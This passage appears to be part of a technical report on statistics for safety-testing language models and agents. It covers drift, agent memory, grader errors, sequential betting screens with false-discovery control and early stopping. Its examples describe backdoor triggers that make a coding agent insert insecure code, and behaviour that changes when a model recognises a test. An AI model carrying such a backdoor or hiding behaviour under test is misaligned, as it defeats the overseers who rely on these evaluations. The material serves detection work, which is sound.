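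Even a model version with fixed weights can behave differently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one such version's answers in June and August. One part of the yes-no bias halved while a related part stayed the same, so an overall score could have missed the change. The model also used its reasoning mode in 59% of the June runs, but in every run of the August configuration that the researchers used to recover its earlier behaviour.

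Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that a bug reduced the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses between 5 August and 4 September 2025. A second bug affected some responses from Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 until 5 September. A tester who ran a candidate string on 1 September and the controls a week later would have compared a faulty system with a repaired one.

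Suppose a model's hit rate, whatever string it is given, is 5% in one week and 1% in the next. The tester runs a harmless candidate 20 times in the first week and 99 controls 20 times each in the second. The candidate then has about a 26% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the tester had run the controls first, the change in hit rate would have hidden real triggers instead.

Sequential ranking tests are especially vulnerable to such changes, because the tester may score the candidate once and then draw controls for days. In a test with a fixed number of controls, the tester can put all 2,000 runs in random order, so that a change affects the candidate and the controls alike. But the tester can then no longer stop after a few controls.

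To keep that option, the tester can run the candidate and a fresh control in pairs, using the same prompt and a random order. As in the earlier comparison of two model versions, the tester bets only on pairs where exactly one produces a hit. The bet stays fair even if the hit rate changes from day to day, as long as both have the same rate at any moment. The tester could multiply the wealth by 1.8 if the hit comes from the candidate and by 0.2 if it comes from the control. For a trigger with a 20% hit rate and controls with a 1% rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about 33 pairs, or 66 runs, on average.

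However, the pairs test whether the candidate has a higher hit rate than the average control, not whether it would rank near the top. Harmless strings differ slightly in their hit rates, so with enough pairs the tester would flag any string that is even a little above average. Betting against a limit of 60% instead of 50%, as described in the previous section, reduces this problem.

A threshold null has no controls, so a change to the model affects it differently. If the tester flags a model for exceeding a 1% limit, the flag is evidence that the model's hit rate was above 1% at some point during the test, but the provider may since have fixed the problem. Likewise, a result below the limit in June does not apply to a model that has changed by August.

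Fixing the version is therefore useful but not sufficient. A tester who runs an open model on their own computers can also fix the software and number format. If the model runs on someone else's server, the tester can record the date of each run and regularly repeat a set of standard prompts to detect changes, though this may miss small ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that, when it finds no change, also gives the size of change it could have missed.

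The same paper shows that the reasoning setting has to stay constant too. A few hundred tokens of reasoning before each answer hid most of the change in a model's behaviour, so a model could pass a safety test with reasoning on and fail it with reasoning off. The test also cannot detect changes that disappear when the model recognises the test.

Tools and graders can also change. A web page may have new content, or a company may update its AI grader. The tester can give the agent saved copies of web pages and grade stored transcripts from the candidate and the controls together, in random order.

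### Memory between runs

Agents often keep notes, files or records of earlier conversations, which can carry information from one run to the next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list memory and retrieved documents among the reasons an agent may act differently on the same request. Fixing the random seed does not remove these differences, because the runs start with different information.

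Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a test network when it starts fresh. In one run it finds a password and saves it in a file that later runs can read, so it succeeds in every run after that. If the tester makes 100 runs and bets on a 10% success rate, the test has about a 60% chance of flagging the agent, even though the agent's success rate from a fresh start is within the 1% limit.

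Memory can also make the tester miss a backdoor. If a trigger makes a coding agent add insecure code to a shared project, the agent may copy that code in later control runs, making the controls look as bad as the candidate.

Caches can have similar effects, because some testing software stores answers and returns the same answer when a prompt is repeated. Ten apparent runs are then one run counted ten times. A cache that stores only intermediate calculations is less harmful, though it can change the rounding.

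The remedy is to restart every run from an identical copy of the environment, with empty memory and no stored answers. Hydari and Iqbal also suggest recorded tool outputs and simulated services in place of live ones. For example, an agent that sends real emails could change how people respond in later runs, and resetting its files would not undo that.

If the agent will have memory in normal use, erasing it could hide the behaviour that matters, so the tester can instead treat a whole session of many tasks as one run and start each session fresh. The null hypothesis might then be that the agent breaks into the network in at most 1% of sessions. Tasks within a session can influence each other freely, but each session takes more computation than a single task.

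Memory between runs makes later results depend on earlier rounds. That dependence also violates the condition under which it is safe to stop an e-BH screen based on results from all the probes.

### Grader errors

The grader from the previous section wrongly records a hit in 2% of harmless runs, so even a model that never misbehaves exceeds a 1% limit.

How often this leads to a flag depends on how the tester bets. A tester who always bets on a 10% hit rate has about an 11% chance of flagging the model within 100 runs. After that, the chance rises little, because this bet tends to lose money at a 2% hit rate. A tester who adapts the bets to the recorded hit rate will almost certainly flag the model eventually, though usually only after hundreds of runs. Extra runs make the false flag more likely because the grader keeps making the same mistake. If 1,000 harmless probes all use this grader,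 a long enough screen would flag nearly all of them.

Larsen found direct evidence of grading errors by looking at requests for which a model had given five identical responses. The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled these responses inconsistently for 9 of 154 requests with one model, but only 1 of 643 with another. A grader's error rate on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate on another.

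Graders can also disagree systematically. Larsen had two AI graders label about 35,000 responses from two models. The graders agreed on 89% of the responses, but one recorded full compliance in 5.6% and the other in 8.3%. With a limit of 7%, the choice of grader could decide whether the tester flags the models.

The safest remedy is for a person to check each recorded hit before it counts. This takes little time when hits are rare, because 100 runs with a 2% false-hit rate produce only about two transcripts to read. Hits that the grader misses lower the test's power but cannot cause false flags under a threshold null.

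If there are too many hits to check, the tester can raise the limit using the formula in the previous section. This requires an uncertain estimate of the grader's false-hit rate. If a person finds that the grader wrongly recorded hits in 6 of 300 harmless transcripts, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.9%. A cautious tester would use the higher figure. If the grader detects 90% of real hits, a limit of 1% on the true hit rate then becomes a limit of about 4.8% on the recorded rate. Raising the limit makes the test less likely to detect true hit rates only slightly above 1%.

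Comparison nulls tolerate grader errors if the errors are equally common for the candidate and the controls. The error rates may differ if the grader sees the candidate string, since a strange phrase in the prompt could make harmless code look suspicious. The tester can avoid this by removing the string from the transcript before grading. Kadadekar took a similar precaution in one experiment by hiding from the grader which other requests had shared the batch. Anyone who checks the candidate's hits by hand should also check the controls' hits, without knowing which hits came from which group.

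### Assumptions and repairs

| Assumption | Violation | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate and controls get the same treatment | The tester uses the worst of several candidate runs | More false flags | Do the same for every control |
| Scores reveal a trigger that works only sometimes | Each string gets a single run | Lower power | Give the candidate and all controls more runs |
| The chance of a hit stays within the limit, whatever happened earlier | The tester repeats the same prompts | More false flags | Draw a fresh prompt for each run, or bet on prompt averages |
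| The model, tools and grader stay the same | A provider changes one of them during the test | More false flags or lower power | Mix candidate and control runs, fix versions and repeat standard prompts |
| Runs do not affect each other | Files, memory or stored answers carry over | More false flags or lower power | Reset everything, or treat a whole session as one run |
| Recorded hits are real | The grader records false hits | More false flags under a threshold null | Have a person confirm hits, or raise the limit |
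| The grader detects real hits | The grader misses some | Lower power | Improve the grader or do more runs |
| The grader treats candidate and controls alike | The grader reacts to the candidate string | More false flags or lower power | Remove the string before grading |

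## How many runs would a screen of 1,000 probes save?

Early stopping can save anywhere from about half the work of a large screen to more than 99.9% of it, depending mainly on what the tester would otherwise have done. The largest savings come from analyses in which each draw was a shuffle of existing data, which takes almost no computation. A developer who pays for every model run can expect to save much less.

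### Savings on brain scans and genes

Fischer and colleagues applied their algorithm to a study of how the visual cortex responds to photographs. The study covered more than 150,000 voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) in eight people. For each voxel, the original researchers fitted a model that predicted its response from the textures in the image, and tested it on held-out images. They then shuffled the image labels 1,000 times, refitting the model each time, to see how often chance gave an equally good result, and applied BH at an FDR of 1%.

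| Method | Average shuffles per voxel | Voxels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of shuffles | 1,000 | 62.8% |
| Anytime-valid Besag-Clifford, h = 3 | 411 | 62.7% |
| Binomial mixture | 245 | 62.2% |
| Anytime-valid Besag-Clifford, h = 1 | 138 | 61.9% |

The binomial mixture saved about three-quarters of the shuffles and lost roughly 900 of the flags. An older adaptive method called AMT, which needs a maximum number of shuffles set in advance, flagged 62.3% of the voxels but used 687 shuffles on average. These figures come from replaying the original researchers' 1,000 published results for each voxel, so they don't show how much computing time the methods would have saved.

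A second analysis, which did measure time, compared the activity of 54,591 genes in two kinds of fat tissue, using 1,050 samples and an FDR of 10%. With a fixed number of shuffles, the analysis took three days and 14 hours. With the anytime-valid Besag-Clifford p-value and h = 15, it took three minutes and 27 seconds, about 1,500 times faster. The two methods flagged 56.4% and 56.9% of the genes. A standard formula that approximates the p-values without shuffling took about two minutes.

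### Why the gene analysis saved so much more

If only one of the 54,591 genes had differed between the tissues, BH would have required a p-value below about 0.0000018 to flag it. A classical Monte Carlo p-value from B shuffles can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so reaching that threshold takes at least 545,909 shuffles per gene. The fixed analysis used five times that number, or about 2.7 million.

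More than half of the genes passed, so the BH limit rose to about 0.057. The Besag-Clifford p-value with h = 15 gets that low after about 260 shuffles. Most of the saving therefore came from not having to plan for the case where only one gene passes. A tester who had known in advance that half the genes would pass could have chosen a much smaller fixed number of shuffles and lost little.

The brain researchers had already taken that risk by using only 1,000 shuffles. The lowest possible p-value is then about 0.001, which is low enough for BH at 1% only if at least 10% of the voxels pass. About 63% did. If fewer than 10% had small p-values, the fixed analysis would have flagged nothing, however strong the evidence. Early stopping could save fewer shuffles here because the fixed number was already low.

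In simulations by Fischer and colleagues with 1,000 hypotheses, 40% of them false, the sequential methods used around 200 draws per hypothesis and had nearly the same power as 10,000 fixed draws. A small fixed number is not a safe substitute, because a fixed design with 200 draws had substantially less power, especially when real effects were few or weak.

Threshold probes have no such floor. If a model's hit rate is at most 1%, the chance of five hits in five runs is at most one in ten billion, so even a few runs can produce a tiny p-value. Guarding against the worst case takes moderately more runs, and early stopping cannot cut the number of runs in a threshold screen by a factor of a thousand.

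### Cheap shuffles and costly runs

Suppose a developer has stored 100 transcripts from a new model and 100 from an old one for each of 1,000 behaviours, and wants to know which hit rates differ between the models. The developer can shuffle the labels "new" and "old" to see how large a difference chance would produce. At 9,999 shuffles per behaviour, the screen needs about 10 million shuffles. That would take about 20 seconds at the speed of the fixed gene analysis, which did roughly half a million shuffles a second.

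Generating the 200,000 transcripts would cost $368,000 at $1.84 each, the average price in the agent tests by Kapoor and colleagues. Stopping the shuffles early would save some of the 20 seconds but wouldn't reduce this cost. Early stopping saves model runs only if each new draw requires a new run.

Some backdoor tests do require new runs. Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate strings, compares each one with its own set of random strings, and runs every string ten times. Guarding against the worst case takes 9,999 random strings per candidate, or about 100 million runs, which would cost $184 million. If 50 candidates are real triggers that no random string ever matches, using the anytime-valid Besag-Clifford p-value with h = 10 would reduce the screen to about 1.6 million runs and the cost to $2.9 million.

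That saves 98%, but sharing the controls would save even more. If all 1,000 candidates are compared with the same 9,999 random strings, the screen takes about 110,000 runs and costs $202,000 without early stopping. BH still controls the FDR because the number of shared controls is fixed.

### The cost of a threshold screen

Each run of a threshold probe is a new run of the model, so stopping early saves money. Suppose 50 of 1,000 probes have a true hit rate of 10% and the other 950 are harmless, with hit rates exactly at the 1% limit. The tester bets on a 10% hit rate, as in the earlier examples, aims for an FDR of 10%, and sets the futility stop at a wealth of 0.05.

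If about 50 probes get flags, the BH limit is 50 × 10%/1,000 = 0.005, so a flag requires a wealth of 200. The average change in the natural logarithm of wealth gives a quick estimate of how long this takes:

real problem: 0.10 × ln 10 + 0.90 × ln 0.909 = 0.144 per run

harmless probe: 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln 0.909 = −0.071 per run.

The logarithm of 200 is 5.30, so a real problem needs about 5.30/0.144 = 37 runs. The logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00, so a harmless probe lasts about 3.00/0.071 = 42 runs. The total is 50 × 37 + 950 × 42, or about 42,000 runs.

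This estimate ignores two details. A hit multiplies the wealth by ten, so the wealth usually jumps well past 200 instead of landing on it, and some real problems reach the futility stop before they are flagged. An exact calculation with binomial probabilities gives an average of about 40 runs per real problem and 42 per harmless probe, so the total is still about 42,000 runs. The screen flags about 48 of the 50 real problems and two harmless probes.

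For comparison, a tester could give every probe the same number of runs. The smallest such design with 95% power depends on whether the tester knows in advance how many real problems there are. If the tester knows there are about 50, they can use a level of 0.005 for each probe, run it 89 times and flag it at five hits. If there might be only one real problem, they have to use a level of 0.0001, run each probe 129 times and flag it at eight hits.

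| Design | Runs per probe | Total runs | Cost at $1.84 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, guarding against the worst case | 129 | 129,000 | $237,000 |
| Fixed, number of real problems known | 89 | 89,000 | $164,000 |
| Betting with a futility stop | 42 on average | 42,000 | $78,000 |

All three designs find about 95% of the real problems. The betting screen uses 53% fewer runs than the fixed design that requires knowing the number of real problems, and 67% fewer than the 129-run fixed design, which does not. The second comparison is usually fairer, because the betting screen does not require knowing that number either.

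The calculation assumes that testing can stop for every real problem at a wealth of 200. The first flags may need more, because the BH limit is stricter when few probes have strong evidence. A lone flag requires a wealth of 10,000. Even if all 50 real problems had to reach that level, they would take about 65 runs each, adding only about 1,300 runs to the total. The calculation also assumes independent runs, independent probes and a grader that makes no mistakes.

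Other tests could improve only a little on these averages for a single probe. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a lower bound on the average number of runs for tests that are certain to flag a real problem eventually. At a level of 0.005, the bound is 37 runs for a probe with a 10% hit rate. The paper also restates a classic result about tests like this one, which stop when a likelihood ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary. If the true rate is exactly 1% or 10%, no other test with the same chances of a false flag and a miss needs fewer runs on average.

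The total cost depends heavily on the price per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a later version of the data from Kapoor and colleagues, found that testing one agent on all eight benchmarks it selected cost a median of roughly $800. Some single tasks cost more than half that. According to Hugging Face, one attempt to reproduce a machine-learning paper in the PaperBench test cost about $400, plus $66 for grading. At $466 a run, the 89-run design would cost $41 million. Early stopping with the betting screen would save $22 million of that, but few organisations could pay the remaining $20 million or so.

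### Most runs go to harmless probes

The 950 harmless probes use about 95% of the runs in the betting screen. About 72% of these probes produce no hits and stop at run 32. Another 18% produce one hit and stop at run 57. The rest take longer, and a few take more than 130 runs.

Flagging real problems early saves little. If the tester uses the 89-run design but stops each probe at its fifth hit, a real problem takes about 49 runs on average instead of 89. That saves about 2,000 runs out of 89,000. Nearly all of the betting screen's savings come from stopping harmless probes early.

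The futility stop is also the main reason the screen misses real problems. A likelihood-ratio bet makes this risk easy to control. A sequence of results that takes the wealth down to 0.05 is 20 times less probable at a 10% hit rate than at a 1% rate. Summed over all such sequences, this means that at most 5% of real problems can end this way. The tester can set a lower threshold to miss fewer problems, but the screen will then take more runs.

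| Stop when wealth falls below | Total runs | Real problems missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23,000 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 42,000 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 64,000 | 1% |

A developer looking for dangerous behaviour may well prefer the bottom row, which still takes far fewer runs than either fixed design. These miss rates apply only to problems with a 10% hit rate. A later section discusses what else remains unknown when a probe is dropped early.

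### Problems closer to the limit

Ling and colleagues note in their survey that the savings from sequential testing depend on how difficult the decision is. In a threshold screen, that depends mostly on how far the real problems' hit rates are above the limit. The next table keeps the limit at 1% and lets the tester bet on the correct rate each time. The fixed designs have 95% power and assume the tester knows there are about 50 real problems.

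| Hit rate of real problems | Betting screen, total runs | Fixed design, total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42,000 | 89,000 |
| 5% | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| 2% | 970,000 | 2.5 million |

The betting screen saves more than half of the runs in every row, but it needs 23 times as many runs in the last row as in the first. At a 2% hit rate, the logarithm of wealth grows by 0.004 per run, compared with 0.144 at 10%. A test that must work for any hit rate above the limit needs even more runs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for some hit rates arbitrarily close to the limit, the number of runs must increase slightly faster than the growth rate shrinks.

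Guessing the rate wrong reduces power. If the tester bets on 10% but a probe's true rate is 5%, the betting screen has about a 55% chance of flagging it, compared with 46% for the 89-run fixed design. The betting screen uses an average of 82 runs on such a probe, counting both flagged and unflagged outcomes. If the true rate is 2%, each design has about a 3% chance of flagging the probe.

Probes with intermediate hit rates also reduce the savings. At a hit rate of about 4%, the logarithm of wealth neither grows nor shrinks on average, and a probe takes about 85 runs. A screen made up entirely of such probes would take nearly as many runs as the 89-run design.

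On the other hand, many harmless probes may have hit rates far below 1%. If they never produce a hit, each one stops at run 32, and the total falls from 42,000 to about 32,000. It cannot fall further without a less cautious futility stop.

Screening for rarer behaviours costs much more. Suppose the limit is 0.01% and the real problems have a hit rate of 0.1%, both a hundred times lower than before. The betting screen then needs about 4.4 million runs, which would cost $8.1 million at $1.84 each, and the corresponding fixed design needs about 9.2 million. The betting screen needs more runs than before because hits are a hundred times rarer, though each one still multiplies the evidence by ten.

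### Fewer or more real problems

With five real problems instead of 50, the BH limit falls to 0.0005 and a flag requires a wealth of 2,000. Each real problem then takes about 55 runs instead of 40, but there are only five, so the total remains between 42,000 and 43,000. The fixed design needs 116 runs per probe even if the tester knows the number of real problems, so the saving rises from 53% to 63%. With 500 real problems, the saving is only 46%, because the BH limit is looser and a fixed design needs only 61 runs per probe.

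Published simulations show the same pattern when the tester can stop each probe separately. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, compared a sequential version of BH with the ordinary fixed-sample version on yes-or-no data. Their null hypothesis was a success rate of at most 40%, and the real effects had a rate of 60%. They adjusted the fixed sample size until both methods missed about the same share of real effects. With between two and 20 hypotheses, the sequential method saved 40% to 57% of the observations. With 20 hypotheses, it saved 57% when no effects were real and 43% when 16 were.

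Bartroff and Song also tried success rates of 50%, halfway between 40% and 60%. Testing ten hypotheses then took 641 observations in total, compared with 338 to 462 when every rate was either 40% or 60%. This was still fewer than the roughly 760 that the fixed design needed in the easier cases.

*Large-scale adaptive multiple testing for sequential data* (2023) reports the opposite pattern for a different method, in simulations with up to 10,000 hypotheses. The method needed 10% to 21% fewer observations than BH when 20% of the hypotheses had real effects, and 40% to 51% fewer when 80% did. It keeps sampling every hypothesis until it can decide all of them, so it cannot drop the harmless ones early. Unlike BH, it also estimates how many effects are real. When 80% are real, BH at a 5% target has an actual FDR of about 1%, and being that strict takes more observations. Part of the larger saving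 therefore comes from allowing more of the false discoveries that the target permits.

Some papers report larger savings, but for an easier task. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports a rule that removes 57% to 97% of planned trials, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of 80% on stored leaderboard results. Both rules stop when a model's average score is precise enough, and neither controls the false discovery rate across many probes.

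### Running in batches

The total of 42,000 assumes the tester checks each probe after every run. This can be slow because each probe's runs must happen one after another, although different probes can run at the same time. A PaperBench attempt takes 12 hours, so a probe with runs that long would need 16 days to reach the futility stop at run 32.

The tester could instead start ten runs of each probe at once and check the results after each batch of ten. A harmless probe without hits would then stop after four batches, or two days. The guarantee still holds, but some probes use a few extra runs, and the total rises to about 51,000 runs. That is 43% below the 89-run design, so a developer who needs results quickly would still keep most of the saving.

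## Do other ways of choosing and stopping runs save more?

The betting screen takes about 42,000 runs and treats each probe separately. Testers can save runs by using the results of all the probes to decide which one to run next. They can also save runs by stopping when their estimate of the hit rate is precise enough, but this only estimates the rate and doesn't test a hypothesis about it.

### Running the most promising probe next

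In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has to divide money between slot machines that look good and machines that are still almost untested, without knowing their payouts. *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control* (Jamieson and Jain, 2018) treats each hypothesis as a machine. After every result, the method samples the unflagged hypothesis with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its observed average plus a margin that shrinks as samples accumulate. A probe can therefore get the next run because its hit rate is high or because it has had few runs.

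This saves runs because flagging a probe takes much more evidence than seeing that it looks promising. A tester who runs every probe equally often also collects that extra evidence on harmless probes. Suppose k of n probes have real problems, and the smallest real problem is Δ above the limit. Ignoring constants and some very slowly growing terms, equal allocation needs at least n ln(n/k)/Δ² runs to find most of the problems, while the bandit method needs n/Δ². With 1,000 probes, the ratio, ln(n/k), is 3.0 if 50 have real problems and 5.3 if five do.

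In simulations with normally distributed data, the bandit method found 95% of the real effects with at most about a third of the samples that equal allocation needed. This was true even when equal allocation stopped sampling each effect once it was flagged.

### What the choice does to false flags

When results decide which probe runs next, a probe's p-value depends on how many runs the other probes used, so the p-values are not independent even if the probes are. Jamieson and Jain's proof allows for this, but it requires a much stricter level for BH: 0.27% for an FDR of 10%. Jamieson and Jain suspected that the correction was partly an artefact of their proof, and used the uncorrected level in their simulations.

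Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, separate choosing what to sample from weighing the evidence. The FDR guarantee comes only from the weighing, so the tester can choose probes by any rule, run several at once and stop at any time. How strict the weighing must be depends on the measure of evidence. The table shows the level required for a 10% FDR with 1,000 probes.

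| Procedure | Dependence between probes | Level to use |
|---|---|---|
| BH | Independent | 2.0% |
| BH | Any | 1.3% |
| e-BH | Any | 10% |

The 2.0% is based on the lowest p-value each probe would reach with unlimited runs. Each probe's current p-value is at least that high. If the probes are independent, these lowest values are independent p-values, and every flag on the tester's list meets the BH limit for them too. But the list may be shorter than the one BH would have produced from the lowest values, so its guarantee is weaker. At level c, the FDR is at most c(1 + ln(1/c)), which equals 10% when c is 2.0%.

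In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the e-BH version needed about as many samples as the BH version, or fewer. The e-values still have to be valid given the results of all the probes.

The correction to BH matters only if the tester stops the screen partway. If the probes are independent and each one runs until it gets a flag or reaches its own fixed futility limit, the order of the runs doesn't affect the final list, so ordinary BH is enough.

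### E-value posterior sampling

An upper confidence bound on the hit rate is hard to use when probes have different limits, or when some compare a string with controls and have no limit at all. Lin, Ma and colleagues solve this in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* by ranking hypotheses by how fast their wealth grows. Their method, e-value posterior sampling (e-PS), works as follows:

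1. Run every probe once.
2. For each unflagged probe, divide the logarithm of its wealth by its number of runs. This gives its average growth per run.
3. For each of these probes, draw a random number from a normal distribution centred on the average growth. Its variance is v divided by the number of runs, where v reflects how much the growth varies from run to run.
4. Run the probe with the largest random number, update its wealth, apply e-BH and return to step 2.

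In this example, three probes all use the bet on a 10% hit rate against a 1% limit. Here v is 0.57, which is 1.1 times the variance of the growth at a 10% hit rate.

| Probe | Runs | Hits | Average growth | Standard deviation of the draw | Chance of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.17 | 58% |
| B | 20 | 0 | −0.095 | 0.17 | 10% |
| C | 2 | 0 | −0.095 | 0.53 | 32% |

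Probe A looks best and usually gets the next run. B and C have the same average growth, but C is run more often than B because two misses are little evidence about it. A greedy rule, which always runs the unflagged probe with the most wealth, would choose A every time until A's wealth fell below C's.

In their main simulations, Lin and colleagues estimated v from each hypothesis's own data. This would work badly for rare behaviours, because a probe with only misses shows no variation. Its random number would always be −0.095, and the method would keep choosing probes that had already produced a hit. A safety tester can calculate v from the bet instead, as in the example.

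The main simulations tested 50 hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of being a real effect, and the real effects were up to one standard deviation in size. Over 500 repetitions with an FDR target of 5%, e-PS found substantially more of the real effects than equal allocation did with the same number of samples. It also generally did better than the greedy rule, by a margin that grew over time. When all the real effects were the same size, e-PS still usually did better, but in the simplest version the greedy rule did better at first.

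The method has also been tested on text from a language model. Some developers watermark their models' text with random numbers, generated from a secret key, that influence the choice of each token. Anyone with the key can find the number, u, for each token. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in ordinary text but tend to be close to 1 in watermarked text. The bet multiplies the wealth by 0.75 − 0.25 ln(1 − u), which averages 1 for ordinary text. A u of 0.99 gives a factor of 1.90, and a u of 0.5 gives 0.92.

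Lin and colleagues used a small open model, OPT-1.3B, to generate five pools of 1,000 texts, each containing 200 watermarked texts. The texts were 200 to 1,200 tokens long. In each of 500 repetitions, the method received 500 texts from one pool and chose, one token at a time, which text to read further. With an FDR target of 10%, e-PS detected substantially more watermarked texts than equal allocation for the same number of tokens. The greedy rule detected more than e-PS at first because it quickly flagged the obvious cases, but e-PS narrowed the gap as the remaining cases became harder.

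All the texts existed before the test began, so choosing well saved reading but no model runs, as with the shuffles in the gene analysis.

### Does choosing the next probe shorten the screen?

In the previous section's screen of 1,000 probes, the greedy rule saves no runs over a futility stop at 0.05 if the tester continues until every unflagged probe's wealth is below 0.05. Under the greedy rule, the tester always runs the unflagged probe with the most wealth. If a probe is flagged when its wealth reaches 200, then by the end each probe has either reached 200 or only just dropped below 0.05. A futility stop at 0.05 allows exactly the same runs, so the total is 42,000 either way.

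The greedy tester flags problems sooner, finding 53% of the real ones after 11,000 runs and 80% after 23,000. It also doesn't require setting a futility threshold in advance.

A tester who runs all unflagged probes in rotation, without a futility stop, needs about 105,000 runs to find 95% of the problems. The greedy rule is therefore about 2.5 times as efficient as rotation, which is close to the factor of three in the bandit simulations. But adding a futility stop to rotation gives the same improvement. Choosing which probe to run next could save more than that if evidence grew much faster for some real problems than for others.

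Harmless probes need repeated runs, whatever order the probes are run in. Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound for methods that control the FDR at every stopping time and find all the real problems with probability 1 − δ. When both error rates are very small, the bound is about ln(1/δ)/0.071 runs for each harmless probe in this example. The same formula gave 42 runs per harmless probe in the previous section, where the accepted chance of missing a given problem was 5%.

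Choosing one run at a time is also slow. If each run took 12 hours, 42,000 runs in a row would take 57 years. The framework of Xu and colleagues lets the tester run many probes at once. Running the 500 highest-ranked probes in each round would cut the total to about six weeks.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise

AISI's software optstop, which Pilditch describes, estimates a model's average score on a group of prompts and stops when the estimate is precise enough. It does not test hypotheses. The usual plan runs every prompt the same number of times.

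The estimate comes from a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each prompt has its own success rate, but the model assumes that these rates cluster around a group average, so results on one prompt also help estimate the others. After every few runs, the software calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the group average with 97% probability if the model is right. Testing of the group stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, 0.05 in the main experiment, or when more runs barely narrow it. A similar rule can end the repeats of a single prompt. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a group that meets neither condition runs to the end of its planned budget.

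The main experiment had nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting called for 2,000 runs, ten for each of 200 prompts. Pilditch carried out all of them and calculated where the software would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut between 57% and 97% of the runs. The scores from the shortened and full evaluations differed by 0.006 on average, and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

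With yes-or-no scores, the kind that safety probes use, the software saved 59% to 84% of the planned runs. These figures depend heavily on the plan having ten repeats. The software stopped after 318 runs in the setting with the largest saving and 815 in the setting with the smallest. Compared with a plan of five repeats, the same stopping points would have saved 68% and 18%. Savings also depend on the chosen width. In another test with 1,500 planned runs, the software used 117 runs for a width of 0.2 and 608 for a width of 0.05.

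Stopping under the first condition guarantees that the interval is narrow, but not that it contains the true value. In a simulation with yes-or-no scores, intervals that should have contained the true average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, and never when the true rate was exactly zero. A narrow interval may also fail to show whether a probe's rate is above a limit. For example, an interval from 0.3% to 4% is narrow enough to stop, but it includes rates both above and below a 1% limit.

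### The safeguard near zero

Stopping early is most dangerous when hits are rare, because a run of misses can look like a precise estimate of zero. So if the estimated rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. A target of 0.05 then requires an interval narrower than 0.01. The rule for intervals that have stopped narrowing also becomes five times as strict.

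None of the nine settings activated this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. The software stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7% when the safeguard was off, but continued to 910 runs and an estimate of 0.8% when it was on.

That test switched the safeguard on below 10% instead of the default 1%. If the software compares the 2.7% estimate with the threshold, the default settings would have allowed the early stop, because 2.7% is above 1%. A tester looking for rare behaviour should probably raise the threshold. Even then, the software is unsuitable for very low limits. For numerical reasons, it keeps every prompt's estimated rate at or above 0.25%, so it could never confirm that a model meets a limit of 0.1%.

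Stopping a whole group can also leave prompts untried. In one of the nine settings, the software stopped after 54 of the 200 prompts. If only one of the 200 prompts brought out a dangerous behaviour and the prompts were run in random order, stopping there would miss it 73% of the time.

### Skipping runs in Inspect

The software works with Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations. AISI's *Early Stopping* documents a general hook that lets testers add a stopping rule of their own. A rule consists of four functions:

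- `start_task` receives the list of prompts and the number of repeats.
- `schedule_sample` decides, before each run, whether to skip it.
- `complete_sample` receives the scores after each run.
- `complete_task` returns any notes for the log, which also lists every skipped run.

A developer could build the betting screen on this hook. `complete_sample` would update the probe's wealth, and `schedule_sample` would skip the remaining runs once the probe was flagged or reached its futility limit. The hook can only skip runs from a fixed plan, so the developer would have to plan enough repeats at the start. It has no function for choosing the next probe, so it is a poor fit for e-PS.

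Runs that finish at different times can also cause false flags. Suppose a developer starts 100 runs of a harmless model at once, each with a 1% chance of a hit. A run ends within an hour if it hits and otherwise continues to a ten-hour limit, so any hits arrive first. If the developer updates the wealth as results arrive, two hits raise it to 100 before any miss counts, and the chance of at least two hits is 26%. The developer can prevent this by updating the wealth in the order the runs started.

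### Saving on grading, or on part of a run

*CELEUS* (2026) also estimates an average score, but its confidence intervals are anytime-valid. The tester starts with the model's answers to a fixed pool of N prompts. A cheaper surrogate, such as a small language model, first guesses the score of every answer. The tester then repeatedly picks an answer at random, favouring those where the surrogate's guess seems unreliable, and has it properly graded.

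Each new grade gives an estimate of the pool's average:

(known scores + guesses for the rest)/N + (new score − its guess)/(N × chance of picking that answer).

If the surrogate is biased, the first part is wrong, but the second part corrects it on average, because dividing by the chance of picking an answer gives more weight to answers the tester rarely picks. The method then bets against each possible value of the pool's average, and the interval consists of the values that no bet has ruled out. A bad surrogate widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid.

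This method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than competing methods. It still needs the model's answers to the whole pool, so it reduces grading but not runs. That helps most when people do the grading. In PaperBench, where the attempts cost far more than the grading, halving the grading cost would save only 7% of the total.

The method also suits rare behaviours poorly if the tester wants to generalise beyond the pool, because the interval then needs an extra margin that depends only on the size of the pool. With 1,000 prompts and a 2.5% chance of error set aside for this step, the margin is 4.7 percentage points on either side. Reducing it to half a point would take nearly 88,000 prompts.

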